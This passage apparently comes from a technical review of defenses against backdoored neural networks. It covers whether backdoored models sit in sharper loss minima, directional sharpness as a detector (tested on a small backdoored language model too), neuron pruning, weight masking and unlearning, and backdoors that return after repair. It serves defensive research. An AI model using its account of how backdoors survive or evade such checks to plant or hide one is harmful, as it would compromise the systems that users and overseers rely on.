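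Wu and Wang's own results show that the two groups differ. By default, they used one search step to find sensitive neurons in a network with a blended-image backdoor. When they searched more thoroughly, taking ten steps at the same large budget of ε = 0.4, their method removed 296 neurons instead of 233, but the ASR afterwards was 31.34% instead of 0.46%. They attribute this to many neurons becoming sensitive at a large budget, which makes the relevant ones hard to identify.

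Iwahana and colleagues counted how many of the neurons with the highest TAC in the last layer before the classifier were also ranked near the top by each repair method. They tested Wu and Wang's method, among others, on CIFAR-10, a set of traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Two unrelated rankings of 512 neurons would share only one or two of their top 5%, about 26 neurons each, by chance.

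One comparison found that existing methods often agree poorly with trigger-activated change (TAC). Reconstructive neuron pruning, which makes the network unlearn clean images and then recover, was the most consistent, but even its overlap with TAC was low on Tiny ImageNet. The results for Wu and Wang's method appear only as curves, so they give no single number for how closely sensitivity to weight changes matches sensitivity to the trigger.

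The choice of layer limits what this comparison can show. Iwahana and colleagues chose the last layer because the effects of earlier neurons accumulate there before reaching the classifier. But a neuron in that layer may have a high TAC only because it passes on a signal from an earlier neuron. Wu and Wang's method can stop the signal at that earlier neuron, so it could remove the backdoor even if it ranks the last-layer neurons quite differently from TAC.

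## Whether backdoored models lie in sharper regions of the loss landscape

A network's loss landscape is the surface formed by its loss at every setting of the weights. Training ends near a minimum, a low point of this surface. A minimum is sharper the faster the loss rises as the weights move away from it. Backdoored networks fail sooner than clean ones when someone perturbs their neurons, which suggests that they may lie near sharper minima. One research group has reported that they do, but the usual measure of sharpness and the neuron test can give conflicting results for the same network.

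### Curvature at a minimum

At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so the curvature determines how fast the loss rises nearby. Let θ be the list of all weights and Δ a small change to them. Then

L(θ+Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry for weights i and j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves.

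The rise depends on the direction of Δ as well as its length. The largest eigenvalue of H, λmax, is the largest curvature in any direction, so a step of length r raises the loss by at most ½λmax·r². A step of length 0.1 can therefore raise the loss by up to 0.05 if λmax is 10, and by up to 0.5 if it is 100.

The other common measure is the trace, the sum of all eigenvalues. In a network with N weights, a step in a random direction raises the loss by ½r²·Tr(H)/N on average. One of the backdoored networks discussed below had a λmax of 573.8 and a trace of 6,625.8. If it has 11 million weights, like ResNet-18, the estimated rise in loss is about 2.9 for a step of 0.1 in the worst direction and about 0.000003 for a random one. Such a network is very sharp in a few directions and flat in nearly all others.

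### Why sharpness and neuron sensitivity can disagree

The Hessian measures the loss's curvature under absolute changes to individual weights, whereas Wu and Wang's perturbation rescales whole neurons. A step of length 0.1 can change a weight of 0.001 to 0.101 or reverse its sign, but a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1 keeps the same weight between 0.0009 and 0.0011. Neuron perturbations may therefore be unable to move the weights in the direction of highest curvature.

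The Hessian also describes the loss only very close to the trained weights, while Wu and Wang tested perturbation budgets of up to 0.3. This difference matters most for dormant ReLU neurons. They output zero on every image and so add nothing to the Hessian, but a larger perturbation may activate them. A backdoor that worked mainly through such neurons could leave λmax low and still make the network fail the neuron test.

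The third difference is a known defect of the Hessian as a measure. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* that one can change the sharpness of a ReLU network at will without changing what it computes. Take a single neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, an input of 1 and a desired output of 1. While the neuron is active, the loss is

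½(vw − 1)²,

and every pair with vw = 1 is a minimum. The largest eigenvalue there works out as v² + w². With w = v = 1 it is 2, but with w = 10 and v = 0.1 it is about 100, although the two networks give the same output for every input. The neuron test treats them alike, because it uses relative changes.

Batch normalisation causes a similar problem. Halving all the weights that feed a normalised channel leaves its output unchanged but quadruples the curvature with respect to those weights. Comparing eigenvalues is therefore only meaningful between networks with weights of similar size. Using the same architecture and training settings helps but doesn't guarantee similar sizes, because the backdoor may change the size of some weights.

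### Eigenvalues of backdoored networks

In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023), Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues measured the Hessian of backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the same group covered more attacks and added a theoretical argument. The two papers use the same architecture (PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18) and share many of their numbers, so they count as one piece of evidence.

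The largest eigenvalues were similar across eight attacks:

| Attack | λmax | Labels of the poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 | Changed |
| Blended image | 715.5 | Changed |
| Trojan (another fixed trigger) | 616.3 | Changed |
| Input-aware | 564.2 | Changed |
| LIRA | 562.8 | Changed |
| ISSBA (invisible trigger, different for each image) | 684.4 | Changed |
| Clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues | 717.6 | Correct |
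| SIG | 514.1 | Correct |

This table has no row for a clean network, so the comparison with one relies on plots. They show that the eigenvalues of a network with the Trojan backdoor spread over a wider range than those of a clean network. Karim and colleagues also tracked λmax during training for a clean network and for networks backdoored by four attacks. The difference was small early on, when none of the networks fitted the data well, and became prominent as they approached their final state. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), with clean accuracy and ASR almost level, λmax was clearly higher in all four backdoored networks than in the clean one. They report the same pattern for other datasets and architectures.

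The timing fits the idea that learning the backdoor sharpens the minimum, and the clean network's curve shows that learning to recognise objects does not produce the same effect on its own. But the size of the gap is hard to judge without knowing how much λmax varies among clean networks trained with different random seeds or learning rates.

Karim and colleagues explain the gap by saying that a backdoored network has to learn two data distributions, the clean one and the poisoned one. In the 2024 paper they trace the instability more specifically to triggered images that don't carry their true label. With true labels, they argue, the network would treat the trigger as an ordinary variation of the image and become a robust clean model. Their table contradicts this, because one of the two clean-label attacks, which don't change any labels, has the highest λmax of the eight attacks.

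It is also unclear which images the loss covers. Karim and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they used the clean training set, but in 2024 they described the data as all training images with their true labels, including those with a trigger. The four networks that appear in both papers have identical starting values to the last decimal, so at least one description must be inaccurate.

On clean images, the network is near a minimum, and λmax is at least loosely comparable with Wu and Wang's test. If the data include triggered images with their true labels, the network is far from a minimum, because it assigns almost all of those images to the target class. The loss then has a steep slope, which ½ΔᵀHΔ omits. The measurement would also differ between clean and backdoored networks simply because only the backdoored ones misclassify triggered images, and that difference would be weak evidence of how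 sensitive they are on clean images.

### The theoretical argument for sharper minima

The theorem in the 2024 paper uses Lipschitz constants, which appeared earlier as limits on how strongly a channel reacts to its input. Here they limit how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the weights move. The gradient of the loss ℓ for an image x has the constant L if

‖∇ℓ(x, θ₁) − ∇ℓ(x, θ₂)‖ ≤ L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

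for every pair of weight settings θ₁ and θ₂. Let L_c be the constant for clean images and L_b the constant for triggered images with their true labels. The theorem states that L_b is a valid constant for the overall loss of the backdoored model, and that L_c is smaller than L_b.

The proof has three steps:

1. Every training image is either clean or triggered, so the change in its gradient is at most the larger of the changes for the two kinds.
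2. At the trained weights θ₁, the network assigns triggered images to the target class, so their loss under the true labels has a steep gradient. A small group of weights controls the response to the trigger. A slight shift to θ₂ disables this response, the network recognises the objects again, and the gradient becomes small. The same shift barely affects clean images.
3. The gradient therefore changes more for triggered images than for clean ones, which makes L_b the larger constant.

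The inequality depends entirely on the second step, which is a verbal argument. That step assumes, based on earlier work including Wu and Wang's, that a small change to a few weights disables the backdoor. Because the theorem assumes a form of sensitivity, it cannot explain where that sensitivity comes from.

The third step doesn't follow from the second, either. A Lipschitz constant must hold for all pairs of weight settings, and the argument covers only one pair. Suppose that between θ₁ and θ₂ the gradient changes at a rate of 1 for clean images and 5 for triggered ones. If the rates for some other pair are 8 and 2, L_c must be at least 8, while L_b may be only 5.

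The constants also cannot distinguish one trained network from another, because they cover all weight settings. A clean and a backdoored network with the same architecture are two points in the same landscape. Comparing L_c with L_b contrasts two sets of images across that whole landscape, but the claim is about the curvature at those two points.

In the last step, Karim and colleagues use an earlier result that the curvature of a loss cannot exceed its Lipschitz constant. But a model with a higher upper bound on curvature isn't necessarily sharper. If the curvature is at most 10 for a clean network and at most 100 for a backdoored one, the clean network's curvature could still be 9 and the backdoored network's 3.

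Another difficulty is that the second step treats a steep loss as a sign of high curvature. With two classes, let m be the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right one. The loss is ln(1 + eᵐ). Its slope with respect to m is p, the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, and its curvature is p(1−p). When m = 10, the slope is almost 1, but the curvature is only about 0.00005. The curvature peaks at 0.25, when the network gives both classes equal probability. This calculation leaves out how the scores themselves curve as the weights change, but it shows that a fully effective backdoor can put triggered images where the loss is steep and almost straight. Much of the curvature may lie further down the slope, where the backdoor begins to fail.

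The claim that backdoored networks are sharper therefore depends on the measured eigenvalues, and the theorem adds little to them.

### Directional sharpness

In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) wanted a fast test of whether a model performs as well on new data as on its training data, and one that would work even if someone had tampered with the training. Backdoors were one of several faults they tried to detect.

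Their starting point is a measure of sharpness that resists rescaling. It multiplies the slope for each weight by the size of that weight and takes the length of the resulting list:

S = ρ‖ |w| ⊙ g ‖,

where g is the gradient and ρ the size of the perturbation. If someone makes a weight ten times larger and compensates elsewhere, its slope becomes ten times smaller and the product stays the same. The measure thus considers relative changes, as the neuron test does, although it lets every weight change separately.

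When computed once on the whole training set, this measure can miss problems because the slopes of different images cancel. If one image has a slope of 3 and another a slope of −3, their average is zero, but either image alone gives a slope of size 3. Tan and colleagues therefore use small random batches. For the simpler version of the measure, which leaves out the factor |w|, they prove that the mean squared sharpness over batches of B images exceeds the squared sharpness over all N images by roughly

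(ρ²/B) · (1/N) Σ‖gᵢ‖²,

where gᵢ is the gradient for image i. The approximation holds if the batches are small and the gradients of different images mostly disagree.

Directional sharpness extends this by measuring how much the sharpness fluctuates as the weights move. The calculation starts from the trained model and usually takes ten steps, each on 16 new training images. Each step records the sharpness s and the loss ℓ for the batch, then updates the weights by sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Like the robust training described earlier, SAM computes each update from weights shifted in a direction that increases the loss, which favours flat regions. The result is the standard deviation of log(s²/ℓ) over these steps.

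The theory only partly supports this final statistic. The formula above concerns the average level of sharpness, which the statistic does not reflect, since doubling every s leaves the standard deviation of the logarithms unchanged. A second theorem states that sharpness stays bounded if SAM keeps the loss bounded around the minimum, and that exponential growth in sharpness proves that the minimum is unstable. But a bounded sequence can still fluctuate widely, so the case for the measure is mainly empirical.

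Tan and colleagues trained pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy, one sound and one faulty, and computed directional sharpness and the ordinary measure S on clean training images. The table gives the faulty model's value as a multiple of the sound model's, converted from their published ratios.

| Fault | Model | Directional sharpness | Ordinary sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 1% poisoned | VGG-16 | 16 | 1.7 |
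| BadNets, 1% poisoned | ResNet-18 | 4.0 | 1.03 |
| Sharpness-aware poisoning, 1% poisoned | ResNet-18 | 63 | 4.6 |
| Backdoor | Small language model | 19 | 1.6 |
| Memorised noise, no trigger | Small language model | 12 | 1.5 |
| 10% random wrong labels | VGG-16 | 5.6 | 1.01 |
| Coloured square tied to the label | VGG-16 | 12 | 1.04 |

Directional sharpness distinguished every backdoored model from its clean counterpart. For ResNet-18 with BadNets, the ordinary measure was practically the same for the backdoored and clean models. This is consistent with the high eigenvalues because S depends on slope rather than curvature. S is zero at any exact minimum, however narrow or broad.

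The sharpness-aware poisoning attack prepares its images so that the backdoor survives differences in how the victim trains the model. It produced the largest gap, and even ordinary sharpness was 4.6 times higher in the backdoored model than in the clean one. But the attack isn't designed to hide the backdoor from a sharpness test, so this result doesn't show how well the measure would work against an attacker who tried to evade it.

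The language models were four-layer GPT-2-style networks, far smaller than today's models. The backdoored one had memorised 99.3% of the backdoor and reached 96.92% accuracy on clean data, against 97.41% for its counterpart. A model that had memorised random noise had almost as high a directional sharpness as the backdoored one. Directional sharpness responds to many kinds of memorisation, so a high value doesn't reveal whether a trigger exists.

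The training method can affect sharpness as much as a backdoor does. Tan and colleagues trained two clean VGG-16 models on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, one with SAM and one with ordinary gradient descent. The directional sharpness was 1.123 with SAM and 5.711 with ordinary gradient descent, a factor of about five. That is more than the factor of four between the clean and the backdoored ResNet-18, although the architectures differ. Someone who receives a model of unknown origin would therefore need similarly trained reference models to interpret its sharpness, and Tan and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold on such models. They report a single ratio for each pair and no spread over repeated training runs, so it is uncertain how reliably the gaps recur.

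### Flattening a model to remove the backdoor

If sharpness were essential to a backdoor, moving the model to a flatter region should remove it. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned backdoored models on clean images with SAM, a method they called FT-SAM. They had observed that backdoor neurons often have weights with large norms, and they wanted to shrink those norms. If FT-SAM removes a backdoor, the cause could therefore be the smaller weights, the flatter minimum or both. The large norms also make the rescaling problem more serious, because they suggest that a backdoor changes the sizes of the weights, on which the Hessian depends.

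The method in the 2024 paper by Karim and colleagues penalises sharpness directly. Computing the Hessian at every step would take too long, so they use the Fisher information matrix F instead. Its trace is the average squared length of the gradient for a single image:

Tr(F) = average over images of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖².

This is the same quantity as (1/N) Σ‖gᵢ‖² in the analysis by Tan and colleagues. One method penalises it to repair a model, and the other uses it to explain why small batches expose a faulty one. The trace is a reasonable but inexact substitute for λmax near a minimum, where negative eigenvalues are small. For example, a Hessian with eigenvalues of 10 and −8 has a λmax of 10 but a trace of only 2.

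The repair minimises the loss on clean images plus two penalties:

L(θ) + η_F·Tr(F) + (η_r/2) Σ F̄ᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)².

The first penalty pushes the model toward a flatter region of the loss landscape. In the second, θ̄ᵢ is a weight's original value and F̄ᵢ measures how much the weight matters for clean images, so the repair can change unimportant weights freely but important ones only slightly. On CIFAR-10 the method uses 500 clean images, 1% of the training set.

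Karim and colleagues, who developed one of the methods, compared it with FT-SAM and with Wu and Wang's pruning on 14 attacks for CIFAR-10 and 11 for ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The figures are average reductions in percentage points.

| Method | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang's pruning | 90.34 | 4.57 | 88.38 | 5.11 |
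| FT-SAM | 94.29 | 4.53 | 94.80 | 4.24 |
| Fisher-guided purification | 95.86 | 2.28 | 95.44 | 2.40 |

All three methods remove most of the backdoors. Karim and colleagues measured how much flattening contributes by running the same repair with and without the flattening penalty against eight attacks. The average ASR fell from 99.7% to 1.5% with the penalty and to 4.6% without it. The penalty therefore accounts for about three percentage points of the reduction, and fine-tuning on clean images with the other penalty accounts for the other 95.

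This comparison doesn't rule out flattening as the cause, because fine-tuning may flatten a model without an explicit penalty. The 2023 paper gives eigenvalues before and after several kinds of fine-tuning on clean images. For the BadNets network they were:

| Fine-tuning | λmax | Trace | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573.8 | 6,625.8 | 100% | 92.96% |
| All layers, ordinary gradient descent | 4.42 | 25.36 | 4.87% | 85.92% |
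| Final layer only, ordinary gradient descent | 556.1 | 6,726.3 | 98.27% | 90.17% |
| Final layer only, natural gradient | 2.79 | 16.94 | 1.86% | 88.32% |

The natural gradient accounts for curvature by multiplying each update by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. Sharpness and the backdoor either both disappear or both survive. However, a repair that changes the network substantially could reduce both without one causing the other.

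The values after repair also need independent confirmation. For all four attacks that appear in both papers, the 2024 table lists the same λmax, trace and ASR for Fisher-guided purification as the 2023 table lists for natural-gradient fine-tuning of the final layer. Two methods that change different weights would hardly agree to every digit. All 16 numbers for Wu and Wang's pruning in 2024 also have the same digits after the decimal point as those for fine-tuning all layers in 2023, such as 8.42 and 4.42 for λmax or 45.36 and 25.36 for the trace, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

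Even if the values are correct, a lower λmax may partly reflect greater confidence. The curvature with respect to the scores follows p(1−p) for correctly classified images too, so if fine-tuning increases the right class's lead over the wrong one from 5 to 10, this curvature falls about 150-fold, although the predicted class stays the same. A fall in λmax from 573.8 to 2.79 therefore need not mean that the network has moved to a fundamentally different region.

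A better test is to remove the sharpness while keeping the backdoor. Karim and colleagues came close to this when they simulated an attacker who adds a sharpness penalty while training on poisoned data. As the weight of the penalty rose from 0 to 0.5, the ASR of a BadNets backdoor fell from 100% to 76.04%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.96% to 91.68%. The penalty made the backdoor harder to plant, which supports a link between backdoors and sharpness. But the backdoor still worked on about three quarters of triggered images, so a flatter model can contain a serious backdoor. The table omits the eigenvalues, so it doesn't show how flat the models became.

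### Backdoors that return after repair

A low ASR means that the trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain much of what it learned about the trigger. For example, natural-gradient fine-tuning of the final layer leaves every earlier neuron unchanged, including any that detect the trigger, and only changes how the final layer uses their outputs.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether such repairs last in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They fine-tuned purified models on very few poisoned images and found that the backdoor quickly returned. They attribute this to the purified models staying too close to the backdoored ones along a low-loss path connecting the two. If they are right, a model could move to a flatter region nearby and still be able to relearn the backdoor.

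*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a repair that deliberately moves a model's weights out of their original region of the loss landscape. It relies on the order of neurons in a layer being arbitrary. Swapping two neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights moves the network to a different point in the landscape but leaves the function it computes exactly the same. The eigenvalues of the Hessian also stay the same, because the swap only reorders the weights.

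Peng and colleagues make a copy of the backdoored model and rearrange its neurons so that they match those of the original as poorly as possible. They then connect the original θ_A and the copy θ_B with a curve,

(1−t)²θ_A + 2t(1−t)θ_M + t²θ_B,

where t runs from 0 to 1, and train the adjustable point θ_M on clean images so that the loss stays low along the whole curve. Both ends contain the backdoor, but nothing in the training preserves it in between. In a PreActResNet18 with an invisible-trigger backdoor, the loss on poisoned images rose considerably towards the middle of the curve. When the second endpoint was only a slightly fine-tuned version of the original, as in an older repair method, that loss stayed low throughout. A second curve, from the middle model back towards the original, then recovers clean accuracy.

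The repair doesn't penalise sharpness, and its two starting models are exactly equally sharp. Peng and colleagues report results comparable to those of the best existing defences on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their theoretical guarantee has a similar limitation to Karim and colleagues' theorem. Peng and colleagues prove that the method raises an upper bound on the loss for poisoned images, which allows that loss to be higher but doesn't ensure that it is.

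## Pruning the sensitive neurons

If the sensitive neurons carry the backdoor, removing them should stop the trigger from working without lowering clean accuracy much. Wu and Wang tested this with a repair method called Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which removes some neurons and leaves the others unchanged. ANP suits this test better than fine-tuning, which may change every weight and so doesn't show which neurons were responsible.

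*Fine-Pruning* (2018), an earlier defense against backdoors, removed dormant neurons. This lowered the ASR from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. ANP instead selects neurons by their response to an adversarial perturbation.

### How ANP chooses neurons

ANP gives each neuron a mask m, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. A mask of 1 keeps the neuron and a mask of 0 removes it. Testing every combination of zeros and ones for 4,810 neurons is impossible, so ANP allows values in between and trains the masks by gradient descent. It looks for the masks that solve

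min over m of [ α·L(m⊙w, b) + (1−α)·max over δ, ξ of L((m+δ)⊙w, (1+ξ)⊙b) ],

with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε. The first term is the loss on clean images after masking, and the second is the loss when an adversarial perturbation comes on top. The coefficient α sets the balance between them. Wu and Wang used α = 0.2, which gives stability under perturbation four times the weight of ordinary accuracy.

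All masks start at 1. ANP then repeats these steps 2,000 times, each time with a batch of 128 clean images:

1. Draw a random δ and ξ for each neuron from the interval between −ε and ε.
2. Move every δ and ξ by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any value that is now outside the budget back to its edge.
4. Change each mask slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted loss in the formula.
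5. Move any mask below 0 or above 1 back to the nearest limit.

Finally, ANP removes every neuron with a mask below 0.2 and resets all other masks to 1. It keeps the biases, because removing them would lower clean accuracy further. In a network with batch normalisation, the masks apply to the scale γ, so a removed channel outputs the constant σ(β) for every image and can no longer respond to a trigger.

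(The published algorithm contains a misprint in step 3. The line for ξ reads ξ ← max(−ε, min(δ, ε)), which would overwrite ξ with δ and discard the step that ξ has just taken. The δ inside the brackets must be a ξ.)

The formula adds the mask m and the perturbation δ, so the loss has the same slope with respect to both. If strengthening a neuron raises the loss on clean images, as one would expect of a backdoor neuron, the search makes δ positive and step 4 then lowers the mask. If weakening a neuron raises the loss, as when the neuron helps to recognise wings, the search makes δ negative and step 4 would raise the mask, but it is already at its limit of 1. Even if both neurons are equally sensitive, ANP removes only the one that raises the loss when strengthened, which makes it more selective than a ranking by sensitivity alone.

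The fresh random start in each round also helps with silent neurons, whose gradient is zero. The neuron with a = 0.5 and b = −1 discussed earlier needs a start that occurs in about one round in 64 at ε = 0.4, so ANP gets about 31 chances to lower the neuron's mask over 2,000 rounds.

### Results on six backdoors

Wu and Wang applied ANP to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.4 and either 500 or 50 clean images. The figures are averages over five runs.

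| Attack | ASR before | ASR, 500 images | ASR, 50 images | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, 500 images | Clean accuracy, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97% | 0.45% | 0.45% | 93.73% | 90.20% | 86.62% |
| Blended image | 100% | 0.46% | 5.70% | 94.82% | 93.44% | 88.12% |
| Input-aware, one target | 98.49% | 0.88% | 1.84% | 93.89% | 92.62% | 88.54% |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 92.88% | 0.86% | 1.43% | 94.10% | 92.79% | 85.66% |
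| Clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues | 99.94% | 3.98% | 0.23% | 93.78% | 92.67% | 86.73% |
| SIG | 94.26% | 0.28% | 2.85% | 93.64% | 93.40% | 89.54% |

With 500 images, ANP almost eliminated all six backdoors and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.47 percentage points. With 50 images, the backdoors still mostly disappeared, but the average drop in clean accuracy rose to about 6.5 points. Wu and Wang write that the ASR always stayed below 5% with 50 images, but their own average for the blended-image attack is higher. That average has a standard deviation of 8.87 points, so the outcome varied greatly between runs. For BadNets, the average and standard deviation are identical for 500 and 50 images, which may be a copying error.

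The original perturbation curves covered only backdoors with a single target class. ANP removed the all-to-all backdoor with little loss of accuracy, so that backdoor's neurons must also have been sensitive enough for the search to find.

When 500 images were available, fine-tuning with a high learning rate reduced the ASR by an average of 94.55 points, almost as much as ANP's 96.44, but also lowered clean accuracy by 7.04 points. Fine-pruning preserved accuracy better, but the blended-image backdoor still had an ASR of 65.39%.

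### Masks learned without perturbation

A network that has lost many useful neurons may stop responding to the trigger, so a low ASR after pruning doesn't prove that the perturbation identified the backdoor neurons. To isolate the effect of the perturbation, Wu and Wang trained masks for a BadNets network with α = 1, which removes the second term from the formula.

Without perturbation, no mask came close to zero, and the ASR stayed high throughout mask training. This is expected near a minimum of the clean loss, where the slopes are close to zero and so barely change the masks. With perturbation, a distinct group of masks fell to zero and the ASR dropped.

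When Wu and Wang removed neurons in order from the smallest mask value to the largest, the ASR became low after about 5% of the neurons, whether or not the masks had been trained with perturbation. Beyond that point, clean accuracy dropped considerably for the masks trained without perturbation but stayed high for the others. The perturbation is thus most useful for separating backdoor neurons from neurons that the network needs for ordinary images. A further control, removing 5% of the neurons at random, would show how much of the fall in ASR comes from damage alone.

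Even with perturbation, the masks don't perfectly separate backdoor neurons from the rest. After 2,000 rounds of mask training, Wu and Wang had to remove about one percentage point more of the neurons (about 48 in ResNet-18) than after fewer rounds before the ASR fell. They suspect that the longer training also gives small mask values to neurons that are sensitive but unrelated to the backdoor.

The number of neurons ANP must remove depends on the type of layer. In the small MNIST network described earlier, removing two convolutional neurons worked better than removing 150 fully connected ones. A backdoor in a network with only fully connected layers was even harder to remove. ANP pruned 560 of that network's 2,000 neurons, which lowered the ASR from 100% to 1.93% but also lowered clean accuracy from 98.08% to 93.86%. Pruning this many neurons is weak evidence about which ones carry the backdoor,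 because the backdoor may be widely spread or the search may have identified it poorly.

### When too many neurons look sensitive

A more thorough search should find backdoor neurons more reliably. Wu and Wang tested this on the blended-image backdoor by varying the number of search steps in each round.

| Budget | Search steps | Neurons removed | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 93.62% |
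| | 2 | 188 | 13.40% | 93.07% |
| | 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 92.95% |
| | 10 | 259 | 0.90% | 92.72% |
| ε = 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
| | 2 | 239 | 1.30% | 94.07% |
| | 5 | 281 | 5.30% | 93.57% |
| | 10 | 296 | 31.34% | 94.28% |

More steps helped at the small budget, as expected, but made the repair worse at the large budget, even though ANP removed more neurons. The ten-step search must therefore have missed some neurons that mattered to the backdoor and that the one-step search had caught. The 296 neurons removed after ten steps mattered little for ordinary images, because clean accuracy stayed within about half a point of its original 94.82%.

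Wu and Wang attribute this to the many neurons that become sensitive at a large budget. For example, one of the invented neurons in the earlier table switches on at a budget of 0.05 and another at 0.33. A budget of 0.1 can activate only the first, but a budget of 0.4 can activate both. If backdoor neurons tend to be like the first and many harmless neurons are like the second, raising the budget hides the difference. Mask training can then make the network more stable in many ways, only some of which involve the backdoor.

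Sensitivity is a useful sign of a backdoor neuron only within a range of perturbation budgets. A perturbation that is too weak misses backdoor neurons, and one that is too strong also flags harmless ones. More search steps can partly make up for a smaller budget, since ten steps at ε = 0.1 gave nearly the same result as one step at ε = 0.4.

With one search step, ANP worked well on a BadNets ResNet-18 across a fairly wide range of settings, with budgets from 0.2 to 0.7 and α from 0.1 to 0.6. But on MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones, mask training failed to converge until Wu and Wang halved the budget from 0.4 to 0.2. Mask thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 gave high clean accuracy and a low ASR across four architectures, including MobileNet-V2. Pruning a fixed percentage of neurons did not transfer as well, because ResNet-18 needed about 5% removed and MobileNet-V2 lost much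 of its accuracy beyond that point.

### Masks on individual weights

In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Chai and Chen (2022) examined two cases where ANP fails. They planted BadNets backdoors targeting class 8 ("ship" in CIFAR-10). With enough clean images, the perturbed ResNet-18 predicted the target class much more often than any other. The original experiment had always used "plane" as the target, so this result is evidence that the errors follow the attacker's choice.

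With only ten images, however, the perturbed network's predictions were spread fairly evenly over the classes. Predictions also did not concentrate on the target class in a small VGG network with six convolutional layers. A plausible reason for the ten-image result is that the search adjusts 9,620 numbers, so there are many ways to make the network misclassify ten specific images. Only a change that has to work on many different images needs something as general as the backdoor.

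The small network presents a different problem because it has fewer channels to spare. When ANP removes a neuron, it removes a whole channel, including anything in it that is useful for ordinary images. Even with 5,000 clean images, ANP lowered the VGG network's accuracy from 86.08% to 58.14% for one attack and left an ASR of 31.70%.

Chai and Chen's method, adversarial weight masking, makes three changes to ANP. It gives every weight its own mask and keeps the intermediate values instead of rounding them to 0 or 1. It also replaces the perturbation of the weights with a search for a trigger, a single pattern Δ that raises the loss when added to every clean image. Finally, it penalises large masks, which pushes the method to weaken more weights. With θ for all the weights, the masks solve

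min over m of [ α·L(x; m⊙θ) + β·max over Δ of L(x+Δ; m⊙θ) + γ·Σ|mᵢ| ],

where the absolute pixel values of Δ may add up to at most τ. (Here β and γ are coefficients and have nothing to do with batch normalisation. The published algorithm has both update signs reversed, so taken literally it would search for the most harmless pattern and the worst masks.)

They added these changes one at a time and tested each version on five attacks against ResNet-18 with ten clean images, one per class. The table gives averages calculated from their results. Their ASR includes images from the target class, so chance level is 10%. They count an ASR below 15% as successful removal.

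| Version | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 36.5% | 60.5% |
| With a mask for every weight | 12.4% | 66.8% |
| With the trigger search as well | 11.8% | 75.7% |
| Full method, with the penalty on masks | 9.8% | 75.1% |

The largest fall in ASR came from the first change, which still uses adversarial weight perturbations. This is surprising because Chai and Chen introduced the trigger search, arguing that perturbing the network doesn't help reveal the backdoor when so few images are available. Their results suggest that the perturbation was still informative and that removing whole neurons was too crude. The trigger search mainly helped preserve clean accuracy.

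Weight masking uses a mask for every weight, so it has about 11 million values to adjust and nearly as much freedom as fine-tuning. It could weaken the backdoor through many small changes without identifying the weights responsible. Its success is therefore less direct evidence of where the backdoor lies than ANP's success is.

### Unlearning clean images

Another way to expose a backdoor is unlearning, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss, so that the network forgets how to classify clean images. Like ANP's search, unlearning changes the weights adversarially, but it adjusts every weight separately and sets no fixed limit on the size of the change.

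In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) made a network unlearn 500 clean images until its accuracy on them was about 10%, no better than guessing. They then froze the damaged weights and trained one mask per neuron to recover as much accuracy as possible on the same images. They removed the neurons with low masks, which they suspected of carrying the backdoor, from the original network.

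Li and colleagues explain that the network reuses its backdoor neurons to make up for lost features. This is hard to reconcile with the masks, since a mask near zero switches a neuron off. They also observe that the unlearned network tends to assign every clean image to the backdoor's target class, which suggests a simpler explanation. If most errors go to that class, the quickest way to recover accuracy is to weaken the neurons that favour it. The masks cannot exceed 1, so they can only weaken neurons, as in ANP.

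The tendency closely matches Wu and Wang's finding. A different search, with much more freedom to choose which weights to change, also made clean images look like the target class.

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues tested 12 attacks against ResNet-18. Their method lowered the average ASR from 96.34% to 5.03%, compared with 14.25% for ANP, and lost less clean accuracy. It also removed fewer neurons for every attack, with a range of 28 to 155 compared with 42 to 199 for ANP. For a blended-image backdoor with random noise as the trigger, it lowered the ASR to 0.33% by removing only 28 neurons. Wu and Wang had removed 233 for a similar attack. Most of those 233 were probably unnecessary to remove, although the networks were not identical and Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data instead of 5%.

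Their BadNets network shows how a backdoor can depend on a group of neurons:

| Neurons removed | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 11 | 95.50% | 92.84% |
| 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
| 41 | 0.20% | 92.22% |
| 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

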